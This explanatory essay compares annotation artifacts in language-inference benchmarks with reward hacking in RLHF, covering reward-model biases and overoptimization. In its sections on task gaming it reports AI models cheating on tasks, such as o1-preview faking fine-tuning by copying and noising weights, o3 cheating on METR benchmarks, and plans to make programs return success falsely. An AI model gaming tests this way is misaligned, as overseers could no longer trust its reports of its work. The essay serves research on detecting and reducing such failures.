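# Where the comparison between benchmark shortcuts and reward hacking breaks down

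## Dataset artifacts and reward hacking: the two failures compared

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build and test systems that work with text. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of examples, each with a known correct answer. A model is trained on one part of the collection and tested on another. Many models have scored well on these benchmarks by using accidental cues, such as a word that appears mostly in examples with one particular answer, while lacking much of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

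Reward hacking occurs in a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. A model hacks its reward when it scores highly through behaviour that the developers did not want to reward. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because flattery earned good ratings.

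In both failures, the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. AI researchers therefore cite dataset artifacts in language benchmarks as a precedent for reward hacking, and they borrow methods from that research. How well the precedent applies depends on how each failure arises.

### Cues in natural language inference

The standard example is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), dominated the task in the late 2010s. MultiNLI covers more genres of text. For both datasets, each crowd worker (a person paid to do small tasks online) received a premise and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

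Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an instance from SNLI. The premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's three hypotheses ran roughly as follows:

- Entailment: there are at least three people on a loading dock.
- Neutral: the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family.
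- Contradiction: the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

All three labels are correct. But someone who had read a few hundred similar hypotheses could guess the labels fairly well from the hypotheses alone. "At least" is typical of entailments, a purpose clause of neutral sentences, and "not" of contradictions.

The likely explanation is that workers found quick recipes. The easiest way to write something true was to make the premise vaguer, so a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors". They could add a reason or an adjective to write a sentence that might be true. To write a false one, they could negate something or say that everyone was asleep, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. Cats are common in SNLI's contradictions, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their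 example, about two dogs running through a field, used "animals outdoors" as the entailment and a purpose clause about catching a stick as the neutral case.

To find the telling words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would produce. Length gave the label away too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. And 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words already present in the premise, against 0.2% of the rest. No single word is very frequent, even among the most predictive ones, so the leak consists of many small habits added together.

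Patterns of this sort are called annotation artifacts. They come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples, and they let a model predict the label without the intended skill. To measure how well these artifacts together predict the label, the same researchers trained a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each example. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences, and gave it the hypotheses without the premises. The model cannot do inference with one of the two sentences missing, yet it correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%, 35.4% and 35.2%.

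That establishes a leak in the data. To test whether high-performing models of the time depended on it, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" set, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" set, which it got wrong. They then retrained three such models, giving them both sentences, and scored them on each set. The MultiNLI columns below are for the test set drawn from the same genres as the training data.

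| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The best of the three, DIIN, falls from 86.5% on the whole SNLI test to 72.7% on the hard part. The paper's conclusion that the field had overestimated its progress on inference seems right, but the numbers do not support the stronger claim that the models had learned only the artifacts. The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and DIIN gets nearly three quarters of them right. Some of the drop may also come from examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

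Later work can separate the cue in the data from the model's use of it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI as small executable tests. They kept ten that reliably predicted a label, then made minimal edits that removed each pattern while preserving the relation between the two sentences. If a trained classifier's prediction shifts after such an edit, the classifier was probably using the pattern. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a successor with stronger pretraining, relied on six. But a model doesn't necessarily use an artifact in the data. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, which multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten.

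Why would a model take it at all? An NLI model is a static classifier: it learns to label a fixed set of examples that it has no part in producing. Training lowers its average error on those examples, and a cue that predicts the label lowers the error whether or not it has anything to do with inference. No individual example needs to be wrong for this to happen. The fault lies in the distribution, in which negation and contradiction go together more often than they do in the language at large. (This is also part of why filtering the artifacts out afterwards turned out to be difficult.)

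*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supplied the general vocabulary. It sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples from the same source, but fail on examples from elsewhere. The intended rule works on all of these. In the paper's toy example, a small network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, but every star in the data is at the top right or bottom left and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network learns position instead of shape. Its score is excellent on test pictures with the same layout, but falls to the level of random guessing once the shapes move. Test data from the same source as the training data therefore can't show which rule the network learned.

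### Training against a reward proxy

Reward hacking takes more terms to explain than dataset artifacts do. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ for each prompt $x$. Training raises a reward proxy, a score that stands in for what the developers want. For chat models, the proxy usually comes from human judgement, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form of RLHF.

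Developers begin with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on good example answers. The result usually serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Next, people compare pairs of outputs to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, which gives any output a numerical score. The fit assumes that the chance of a person preferring output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

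$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. Fitting adjusts $\phi$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last step the developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

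The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the starting point. KL divergence measures that distance in nats, as the average, over the policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how much more probable the output is under the policy than under the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference policy rarely produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy that has moved 10 nats must have gained more than one point of average reward to score higher on the whole objective than it did at the start.

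The penalty is meant partly to preserve the model's existing abilities during fine-tuning and partly to account for the reward model's limits. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes it as keeping the scores relevant to the policy. The labellers compared outputs of the reference policy, so a reward model fitted to their choices has little information about outputs unlike those.

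For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, a program that compares a final answer with a stored one or runs tests on code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Flattery doesn't affect a checker's result, but the checker is still a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented working earn the same reward if they end in the same number.

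*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking by comparing a proxy reward with a true reward, which captures what the developers really want. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy can fail this demanding standard however well it agrees with the true reward on average.

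### Two senses of reward hacking

People also use "reward hacking" for something that need not involve a training reward. The LessWrong forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming.

In misspecified-reward exploitation, a policy learns during training to earn high reward through a strategy that the developers would not have wanted to reward. A robot arm meant to stack a red brick on a blue one learns to flip the red brick over instead. A racing boat learns to circle and collect bonus items. A language model becomes sycophantic because the reward model scored agreement slightly too highly. Behaviour alone is not enough to diagnose any of these, because the diagnosis depends on the reward function used in training.

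Task gaming is cheating on a task when the model has information about the test, or another measure of success, from its instructions or surroundings. In one case from the post, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After a few failed attempts, the model had the script copy a reference model and add random noise to the weights to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. This counts as task gaming because of the behaviour alone, and the model may never have been rewarded for anything like it.

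Much of the best-known evidence concerns task gaming. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of leading models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, METR's general task collection. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and it occurred in every run of one task. METR suggests this is because RE-Bench gave the model access to the entire scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model differed.

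The two senses are connected, but how closely is disputed. METR noted that o3 received no reward for its scores on these evaluations, and took the cheating as evidence that the model had learned in training to cheat for reward. The LessWrong post calls this one plausible cause among several. Sound training might also instill a persistence that later leads the model to cheat.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this point. The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by unintended means, and compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed the settings more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and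 43% elsewhere. This fits METR's view, since much of the training involved code, but it does not settle the matter. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have generalised from harmless training, and some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

Combining all reward hacking into a single rate would be a mistake, because the term covers different mechanisms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, lists four: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment the tests run in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

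Annotation artifacts are comparable to the exploitation of a flawed training reward, but not to task gaming on its own. A classifier that answers "contradiction" because a sentence contains "nobody" has no information about a test or a scoring function. It has the habit because the habit lowered its error during training, just as a policy can have a habit because it raised its reward during training. When a model cheats on visible tests and training rewards the cheating, the case is both task gaming and exploitation of a flawed reward, so the comparison applies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints reasoning of this kind from OpenAI models in the middle of training, including a plan to make a program return success immediately whenever its input is empty.

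### Who draws the comparison, and what they infer

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) classed both failures as shortcut learning. Their survey covers annotation artifacts in language data and an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. They treat reward functions as another place where unexpected shortcuts can occur. Google DeepMind (2020) also used the word "shortcut" in an article on specification gaming, a near-synonym for reward hacking, with a collection of around 60 examples.

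Geirhos and colleagues drew advice about testing from the grouping. They recommend that researchers make it standard to test on data that differ systematically from the training data, and check whether a crude baseline does surprisingly well, as the hypothesis-only classifier did. They also recommend crediting a model with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot explain the result. A useful test of this kind also needs a well-defined intended solution, which is not easy to supply in open-ended conversation.

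From about 2024 the comparison became common in work on reward models. Deng and Yang (2024) started from Lilian Weng's remark that shortcut learning in classification is closely related to reward hacking, and extended it to preference data, where training will favour length if people tend to prefer answers that happen to be long. Ye and colleagues recast reward hacking as the shortcut problem already known from classifiers. They inferred that remedies should carry over, in particular methods that force a model's output to stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes. A reward model should therefore give an answer the same score whatever its length or tone. But they noted that the older methods need labels for the irrelevant features, which preference data seldom have.

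In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues strengthen the link by observing that fitting a reward model to preference pairs is equivalent to binary classification. They infer that collecting more data will not help, because a larger sample of skewed preferences is still skewed. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that after the reward model learns the shortcut, the policy exploits it. They object to remedies that require developers to name the offending feature in advance, since nobody can list every exploit.

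Diagnostic tools carry over as well. Ravuru and Srivastava took the procedure that had recovered negation and word overlap as cues in MultiNLI and ran its discovery stage on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. There it identified length, formatting and refusal phrases as cues. That part of the work involved no reward model, so the result shows that the preference data contains these cues, but not whether any reward model relies on them.

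All of these cases compare the reward model, which is effectively a classifier, with an NLI classifier. The policy's role is mainly to exploit the reward model's errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, come closer to comparing the policy itself. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, and planted a flaw in either the questions or the checker. The flawed questions had index numbers that matched the correct answers, a stand-in for the recurring correlations that real training data can contain, and were paired with a sound checker. In the other version, the questions were clean, but the checker accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the correct answer. They continued training in each version until the reward exceeded that of a model trained without any flaw. The model that had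 learned to use the index numbers did badly when they were removed.

An artifact in the training questions can therefore become a reward exploit even if the reward contains no mistake. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists unintended hints in the training data as a source of reward hacking, alongside loopholes in the reward model or checker.

The survey by Wang and colleagues draws a more pessimistic conclusion than the rest. It treats shortcut learning as the first stage of a progression in which a policy begins with padded or flattering answers and may end by manipulating its evaluator or rewriting its own tests. Nothing in the NLI record corresponds to the later stages. The survey bases its case for them on experiments with large language models and presents its unifying account as a hypothesis.

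Three differences between dataset artifacts and reward hacking affect what can be inferred from one about the other. First, the learners may exploit a flaw to different degrees, because a static classifier fits a fixed set of labelled examples while reinforcement learning searches for outputs with the highest score. Second, crowd workers wrote the sentences that an NLI classifier labels, whereas a policy writes the text that its own reward depends on. Third, fixing a known flaw and retraining may have different results, because the new training run can respond to whatever flaws remain.

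People can also disagree about what the language-benchmark record itself shows. On one reading, developers can expect to catch reward exploits in time, because researchers exposed the dataset artifacts with simple tools, published harder tests, and corrected the field's estimate of its progress. On the other, people will find reward exploits after the fact, as they did with the artifacts in SNLI. The hypothesis-only result for SNLI appeared three years after the dataset, when models had already scored highly on it.

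## Where the comparison is exact: reward models trained on labelled preferences

The reward model in RLHF is a static classifier, so it can be compared directly with an NLI model. Developers fix its training pairs and their labels before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not help produce the responses. If the preferred responses share an accidental feature, the model learns to reward that feature, for the same reason that NLI models learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

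### Logistic regression on score differences

The formula that developers use to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method of ranking from paired comparisons. Written out for two responses with scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, it is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l),$$

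where the second step divides top and bottom by $e^{r_w}$. Comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to an added constant, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out. A score of 3 means nothing without another score to set beside it.

Yang and colleagues describe the usual construction of a reward model. Developers take a fine-tuned language model, keep the part that turns a prompt and response into a vector of features $h$, and add a small linear layer, the reward head, which computes $r=w^\top h+b$. Putting this into the formula gives

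$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(w^\top(h_w-h_l)\big).$$

The constant $b$ cancels, leaving logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. The features here are differences between two responses. Unlike in plain logistic regression, training usually adjusts the underlying language model as well as the weights $w$, but this was also true of BERT on MultiNLI.

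Training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m=r_w-r_l$ is the margin. For a single pair, a step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(h_w-h_l).$$

Each preference pair trains the reward head to give higher scores to whatever the preferred response had more of, and the update is largest when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. If the preferred response was both more accurate and longer, the update increases the reward for both accuracy and length.

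*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses that a reward model has to score every prompt and response with one network. It must also score responses that nobody has compared with anything, so it has to rely on features that many responses share, and some of those will be accidental. A chess tournament avoids this problem because statisticians estimate each player's strength separately, from that player's own games.

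Yang and colleagues deliberately created such an annotation artifact by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 16 times in 17. They had also fine-tuned the underlying language model on answers that mostly began with the phrase. For the test, they added it to 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones, so that it carried no information about which was preferred. A standard reward model had learned the artifact and picked the preferred answer 59.2% of the time, against 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase.

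Reward modelling has a rough counterpart to the hypothesis-only baseline. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports training reward models on responses cut to the first 50% or 40% of their tokens. On three datasets, this made little difference to the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and sometimes improved them. This is weaker evidence than the NLI result, because the first half of an answer often does show whether the answer is any good, whereas nobody can judge entailment without the premise.

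The same difficulty affects searches for cues in preference data. The strongest surface pattern Ravuru and Srivastava found in RewardBench2 was apologetic refusal in the safety questions, which multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by 161. By comparison, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction label in MultiNLI by only 2.86. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so the pattern may be part of what the labels were meant to record. Calling a feature of preference data an artifact requires separate evidence of how much people value it.

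### Five features that reward models overvalue

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected that evidence for five features of chatbot answers:

- length, meaning extra words that add little;
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose;
- jargon, meaning technical terms that the question does not call for;
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to think;
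- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

To isolate each of these features, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in the chosen feature. Comparing naturally occurring answers would not isolate them, since long answers also tend to contain more lists and more facts. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to amplify the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any traces left by rewriting would appear in both.

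They used 100 queries per feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that express an opinion ("Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"), and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about NLP research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise.

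Two measures summarise the results. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the amplified version in pair $i$ minus the score of the plain one, and let $H_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the amplified version and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big|\,\mathbb 1[\Delta s_i>0]-H_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the amplified version. A high skew is a problem only if people don't share the preference, so it should be compared with the human skew. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. A model that picks the flattering answer as often as people do, but always on the wrong pairs, matches the human skew and is still completely miscalibrated.

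The researchers tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Miscalibration varied widely between features. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration on structure was only about 13%. The gap was larger for length, where the models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. On jargon, the models chose the answer containing it 47.5% of the time and people only 20.9%, and miscalibration exceeded 50%. Two judges choosing independently, one at the models' rate and one at people's, would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on this feature carried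 essentially no information about what people wanted.

The training data may have taught the models this preference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In a logistic regression with structure as the only feature, the best-fitting weight would be $\ln(0.655/0.345)\approx0.64$, so every structured response would earn 0.64 points regardless of its content.

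Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these choices to human annotators, but according to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), people labelled only 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs in the collection's first release. GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and an earlier reward model called ArmoRM labelled the remaining 59,539. (The reward models in the study used a second release, which dropped about 5,000 of ArmoRM's pairs.) The collection's developers noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones, and they lowered the small model's scores by hand before choosing which pairs to keep. Some of the imbalance may therefore have passed from one reward model to the next. The comparison with NLI still holds, because a classifier fits the labels it gets, but "human preference" accurately describes only a minority of these labels.

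The study also correlated each feature with preferences on the counterfactual pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, because it shows that the model clearly favoured the features on average while people slightly disfavoured them.

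This makes training data a likely but unproven cause. The labels did favour structure and jargon. But for length and vagueness, the correlation in the training labels was close to the one among the human judges, so a simple imbalance in the labels does not explain why the correlation was so much stronger in the models. Some biases also come from the underlying language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, separately from the effect of their preference data. Similarly, in NLI, BERT and RoBERTa learned different shortcuts from identical examples.

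### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Changing the data is a better test of the training-data explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response only. The gradient step on such a pair lowers the feature's weight. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and mixed in some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features.

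Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores barely moved. By feature, the changes in percentage points were:

| Feature | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
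| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The improvements in miscalibration are distinguishable from zero only for jargon and vagueness, and the vagueness result depends on the researchers' own judgements. Still, about 1,000 examples for each feature changed the models substantially, which is good evidence that the models had learned the preference and can unlearn it.

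The results for structure and sycophancy show the cost of the method. The new pairs teach that the feature is bad, without exception. The models had liked structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so pushing both down moved the models away from human judgement. Someone has to know the direction and size of a bias before correcting it this way, and that means collecting human judgements feature by feature. (NLP researchers had tried similar repairs on their own datasets.)

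### Finding shortcuts while the reward model trains

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a reward model's dependence on surface features as it forms. It starts from the observation that a long or well-formatted preferred answer does no damage if the model would prefer it anyway. The method therefore focuses on whether the current model's ranking depends on the surface feature, which can change during training.

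Before training, simple rules produce altered versions of each preferred response: they strip headings and bullets, shorten repetitive text, or replace confident and flattering phrases with neutral ones. Checks discard versions that have lost too much of the original wording and, for mathematics and code, any that have lost a number. During training, the current reward model scores the altered versions against the same rejected response. With $m_i$ as the original margin for pair $i$ and $m_{i,k}$ as the margin after edit $k$ of $K_i$, the pair's sensitivity and its weight in the loss are

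$$s_i=\frac1{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\Big(|m_i-m_{i,k}|+\mu\,\mathbb 1[m_{i,k}<0]\Big),\qquad w_i=\max(0.1,\;1-s_i).$$

The second term in the sum adds a penalty $\mu$ whenever the edit reverses the preference, so a pair whose ranking depends on its formatting counts for as little as a tenth of a normal pair until the model stops depending on the formatting.

The researchers trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench. In the hard part of that benchmark, style favours the worse answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on this part rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Scores on the easy part hardly changed, and computation increased by 12 to 13%.

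When the researchers computed the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard part, which is worse than doing nothing. Recomputing them more often raised the score steadily. Which pairs are harmful depends on what the model has learned so far, so inspecting the dataset once could not have identified them.

These are real gains from a low base. Random guessing would score 50% on the hard part, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. Other reward models start similarly low. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five existing reward models, which averaged 52.5% on the same test, and raised that average to 60.8% by editing only the weights of the reward head.

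DynaCF also looks only for cues on its list, which covers length, formatting, verbosity and tone. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not need a list. It trains a language model to describe, in plain words, which feature led a reward model to score one response above another. It then tests each proposed feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For between 38% and 48% of the trained model's proposals, depending on the models involved, the score changed in the expected direction both times. That is enough to make the method useful for discovering features, but the reward model's scores cannot show which of the confirmed features are irrelevant to quality.

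### Limits of the exact case

The argument applies only to reward models. Developers write unit tests and answer checkers by hand, so these programs have no training set from which to learn an accidental correlation. A checker that accepts a wrong answer has a bug or an omission, and neither a partial-input baseline nor a relabelled dataset would reveal or fix it. Developers can read the checker's code, which they can't do with a reward head. They can learn little about such defects from the NLI record.

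The comparison only partly fits language models used as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two answers was better. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their developers had trained them for much more than ranking pairs, so outsiders can't trace the bias to a particular set of labels.

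A biased reward model is also harmless until someone uses its scores to pick the best of many responses or to train a policy. An NLI classifier's labels are its final output, so each wrong label is an error that reaches a user. Selecting for high reward can turn a slight bias toward length into very long answers, and accuracy on labelled pairs is a poor guide to the effects of that selection. Yang and colleagues compared a standard reward model for mathematics with InfoRM, which was designed to filter out irrelevant information. The standard model ranked 67.9% of test pairs correctly and InfoRM ranked 66.1%, but the policies trained against them solved 67.8% and 48.0% of the problems, respectively.

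## Fitting fixed examples and searching for the highest score

A slight bias in a reward model can change a policy drastically, because training shifts the policy's probability toward whichever outputs score highest and can keep doing so for as long as the score goes up. Researchers call the strength of this push optimization pressure. A classifier, by contrast, is trained to match labels on a fixed set of examples.

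### What a cue costs a classifier

On a fixed set of examples, relying on a cue makes a classifier mislabel at most the share of examples that the cue gets wrong. The hypothesis-only model that Gururangan and colleagues trained could use only cues, and it mislabelled 33% of the SNLI test set. An NLI model that saw both sentences but used only those cues would have done equally badly. Longer training would not have made it much worse, because training doesn't change how many of SNLI's contradictions contain "not". The cue may fail more often on data from other sources, but the resulting error rate is still the share of those examples that the cue gets wrong.

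Fitting also limits how much weight a cue receives. Logistic regression sets the weight on a feature so that the predicted frequency matches the observed one. In the Skywork sample described earlier, a 65.5% tendency to favour structure gave a weight of 0.64. A larger weight would make the predictions worse, so training would reduce it.

A policy has no such stopping point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write out the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

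$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best possible policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 points multiplies the odds of a structured answer by $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. If the reference policy structured half of its answers, and structure had nothing to do with the rest of the reward, the trained policy would structure 99.8% of its answers, even though the labels favored structure only 65.5% of the time. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because going from structuring half of the answers to structuring all of them adds at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence.

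An error that is rare under the base model may become common under a trained policy, an effect that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls amplification. The same can happen when developers pick the model's highest-scoring outputs without changing the model.

### A worked example

The habit of structuring answers can at worst become universal. Length has no such ceiling, and in a slightly richer example the damage grows without limit. Give every output two features, quality $q$ and length $a$, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, both follow a standard normal distribution, independently of each other. The proxy and the true value are

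$$\text{proxy}=q+0.5a,\qquad \text{true value}=q-0.2a^2.$$

The proxy rewards answers in proportion to their length, but an answer's true value falls as its length moves away from the usual in either direction. The proxy is still fairly accurate on ordinary outputs, scoring the better of two random outputs from the reference policy higher about 85% of the time.

Reweighting the policy by $e^{t\times\text{proxy}}$ gives the exact solution above with $t=1/\beta$. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{tq}$ moves its centre from 0 to $t$ without changing its spread, so average quality becomes $t$ and average length becomes $0.5t$. The average proxy score rises by $t+0.25t=1.25t$. The average of $a^2$ rises by $0.25t^2$, so the true value changes by $t-0.05t^2$. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, $0.625t^2$.

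| $t$ | $\beta$ | Proxy gain | True gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 5 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 37.5 | −15 | 562.5 |

The true gain peaks at $t=10$. At $t=20$ the policy is no better than before training, and at $t=30$ it is far worse. The proxy never changed and its average score rose linearly throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no warning. By $t=10$, the proxy ranks pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly only about half the time. A static classifier that used the same proxy to judge reference outputs would keep misjudging 15% of pairs.

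But pressure alone doesn't make the true value fall. If extra length were harmless and the true value were simply $q$, the true gain would be $t$, or 80% of the proxy gain at every level of pressure. Some effort would be wasted, but more pressure would always help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss these two cases as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the regressional form, optimization partly selects for noise. In the extremal form, it carries the policy to outputs where the relation between proxy and value no longer holds. They suspect that the extremal form caused most of the decline in their experiments, and also use answer length to illustrate it.

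### Measurements against a gold reward

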